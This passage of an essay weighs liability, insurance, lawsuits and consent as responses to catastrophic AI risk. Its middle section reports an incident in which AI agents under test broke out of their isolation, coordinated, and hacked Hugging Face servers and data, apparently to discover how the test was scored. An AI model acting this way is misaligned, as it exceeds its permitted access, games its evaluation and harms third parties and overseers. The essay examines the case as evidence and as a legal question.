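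Weil has since given insurance a larger role. According to the announcement of a talk scheduled for February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026), his framework combines punitive damages, strict liability (a company pays for harm even if it was careful), and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance would spread the cost more evenly, because every company would pay premiums whether or not it had an accident. But it could not cover extinction, because there would be no insurer to pay and nobody to receive the money.

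### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 may be the kind of case Weil has in mind. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It meant to isolate the agents, which were copies of the models working on separate tasks, from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which studies the capabilities and behaviour of AI systems, thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and many of them had impossible tasks.

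Some of the harm materialized. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face described rebuilding the affected machines, replacing stolen credentials and bringing in outside investigators. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It later found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, as IBTimes UK reports in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

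These are real losses, but a company can pay for them. People were alarmed mostly by harm that had not happened. Agents with similar access and different aims might have corrupted software that many other organizations use, and more capable agents might be much harder to stop. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". The phrase suits the predictor thesis well, since a warning is valuable as evidence of later dangers.

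The attack is good evidence that capable agents can get past the barriers companies build and can cooperate in ways that nobody intended. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because these agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of trying to harm people. A pessimist can fairly reply that nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face, and that a more capable system might do much more harm in pursuit of an equally trivial goal. How much the attack should raise someone's estimate of extinction risk depends on which of these points they find more important.

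To set damages under Weil's formula, a court would have to settle that question using estimates that differ by a factor of thousands. It might have few cases to learn from. One of the investigators suggested in Planned Obsolescence that the attack "might be the last one we get" before something worse.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

An advocacy group sued OpenAI in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the company called the suit without merit. California sued on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

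One of California's claims is that OpenAI has created a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in a statement, quoted in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on California's claims when it sued.

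Bonta's principle covers endangering people as well as injuring them, but the suit does not seek compensation for everyone who was at risk. It asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits it made through misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. Someone who accepts the predictor thesis can support all of these remedies as a way to prevent future attacks. The penalties alone might not prevent much, since 80 violations by each of the two named companies would come to at most $400,000. An order to test models more safely would probably matter more.

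### Deciding for other people

People who object to exposure without consent need not rely on any estimate. Suppose a trustee secretly stakes your savings on a bet with excellent odds. He wins, puts your money back and keeps the winnings. You have lost nothing, and you might have taken the bet yourself, but you can still complain that the decision was yours to make. Similarly, even if advanced AI is a good bet for humanity, its developers are staking other people's lives and will keep a large share of the winnings. This objection applies even when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, which is when the first objection fails.

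Hurd could reply that the trustee wronged you as soon as he took your money, before he ran any risk with it. The developers have taken nothing from the people they endanger. That difference is real, but it probably doesn't settle whether the developers wrong those people. A thief who returns the money leaves his victim alive, and most people care more about who may gamble with their lives than about who may gamble with their savings.

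The possibility of extinction makes this harder to answer. If Shooter kills Target, other people can hold Shooter to account on her behalf, but after an extinction nobody would be left to do that. The no-wrong thesis implies that nobody has a complaint if the gamble succeeds, and if it fails, nobody is alive to make one, so nobody could ever correctly tell the developers, "You wronged me by taking that gamble."

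Defenders of the no-wrong thesis can answer that people may enforce a right before anyone violates it, as the farmer does when she gets an injunction against the factory upstream. People alive now can demand that developers stop because they might be harmed, and governments can act on that demand. This is a good answer about prevention, but it does not help the survivors of a successful gamble. They could condemn the developers' recklessness but could not claim that the developers owed them an apology.

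The consent objection has its own difficulty because nobody could get eight billion people to agree. Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would block almost any large project, so he asks instead for collective consent through elections in which well-informed voters consider the risk from AI. But even if a majority voted in favour, those who voted against would not have consented. If exposing people to a risk without their consent wrongs each of them, it would still wrong the minority, unless a fair vote can justify what would otherwise violate their rights. An American election would also leave out about 96 per cent of the people at risk.

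*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead treats the threat to human survival as a matter for the right to life in international law. A duty on governments to protect that right would not require everyone's agreement. But it would not settle how much risk is acceptable because, as the article accepts, AI might also help protect lives, for example by limiting disease outbreaks.

Häggström also has a reason for wanting a vote that does not depend on the risk of extinction. Even if the companies' plans succeed, he expects AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it would be unjust to make these changes without democratic consent. Someone who holds the no-wrong thesis can agree, because the changes would actually happen to people.
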